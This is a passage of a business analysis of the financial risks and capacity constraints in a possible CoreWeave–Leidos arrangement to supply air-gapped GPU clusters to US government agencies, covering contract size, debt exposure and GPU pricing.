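Lenders have become a little more flexible, too. In August, CoreWeave closed its first loan backed partly by shorter contracts. Intrator said many businesses want to sign for two or three years, which this kind of loan makes possible. Lending against a one-year order with options would go further, but agencies have a good record of renewing services they depend on, and a lender might count that in CoreWeave's favor.

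### How small a first contract would be

No contract exists yet under the partnership, so the size of any contract can only be gauged by comparison. Leidos's $454.9 million Cloud One contract with the Air Force is a useful reference. A contract of that value would equal about 0.34% of CoreWeave's backlog and eleven or twelve days of its revenue. CoreWeave would probably receive less than the full value, because Leidos would keep part of the money if it held the contract.

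The same contract would matter more to Leidos because it would equal about 2.6% of one year's revenue, though Leidos would presumably earn the money over several years.

A ten-megawatt installation would also be small for CoreWeave, at about 0.7% of the 1.5 gigawatts it had active in June 2026. For an agency, though, it would be big. It would hold about 66 racks, enough by the earlier estimate for more than 90,000 analysts to ask a question every minute.

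A first site might be closer to the six racks considered earlier. At $25 million per megawatt, those would cost roughly $23 million, not including the cost of building the SCIF. CoreWeave plans capital spending of more than $100 million a day in 2026, so $23 million is about five hours of spending. It can pay for six racks, even if the agency might leave after a year. Its finances would become a serious obstacle only if the government wanted something on the scale of AWS's plan for 100,000 GPUs.

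### What if CoreWeave runs into financial trouble?

CoreWeave's other debts are a bigger risk to an agency than the cost of the agency's own cluster. Cape Fear Advisors found that the parent company guarantees most of the loans on individual deals. If a large AI laboratory stopped paying CoreWeave, the parent might have to cover the loan payments itself, and a small classified site would be an easy place to cut spending on engineers or spare parts.

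AWS, Microsoft and Google pose much less of this risk. Global Data Center Hub notes that the largest technology companies pay for their data centres out of operating cash, while CoreWeave has to rely on outside funding. An agency comparing bids could reasonably count this against CoreWeave.

CoreWeave can answer that it has $132.5 billion in signed contracts and that even its older chips are nearly all in use. Creditors would have good reason to keep such a company running, and American companies usually keep operating while they restructure their debts in court. This argument is fairly convincing for the company as a whole, but less so for a few racks that creditors can't inspect and that earn almost nothing compared with the rest of the business.

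A cluster built to run without a connection to CoreWeave, with Leidos's staff on site, should keep working if CoreWeave gets into difficulty. Its software would gradually become outdated, though, because nobody would be updating it or fixing its faults. The agency could prepare by negotiating a right to buy the machines, a copy of the platform's source code that Leidos could use if CoreWeave stopped supporting it, and a promise from any lender not to repossess equipment in use.

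If CoreWeave ran short of money, it might accept a rescue from a foreign investor, and officials would then have to reassess who controls the company. In the worst case, the agency could have a working cluster that CoreWeave was no longer allowed to access.

### Competing with commercial customers for GPUs

CoreWeave could also leave an agency short of computing capacity because other customers have already bought it. This can happen even while investors doubt the company. Its bonds fell sharply between its August and November results, although it had described its near-term capacity as effectively sold out.

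CoreWeave also raised prices by about 25% across its products in July, and it was passing on higher component costs as well. Fortune (2026) reported that prices for access to Nvidia's latest chips were setting records and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. After a 25% increase, an agency with a fixed budget could rent 20% less computing capacity. If it had asked Congress for enough money for six racks, it could afford only four, with some money left over.

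Waiting for approval makes the competition worse. At CoreWeave's average revenue per megawatt, six racks would earn about $750,000 a month from commercial customers. If they sat idle in a SCIF for eight months while an assessor finished testing, CoreWeave would give up $6 million in revenue, more than a quarter of the racks' cost. CoreWeave would want the agency to pay for that time, or it would deliver the racks as late as it could.

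Once the racks are in place, commercial customers can't outbid the agency for them, because they couldn't use air-gapped machines. The agency could be outbid again when it wanted more racks or came to renew. It can limit the risk at renewal by fixing the price of each option year in the original contract. For new racks, defence officials can put a priority rating on the order, which obliges the supplier to fill it before commercial orders but doesn't lower the price of the GPUs.
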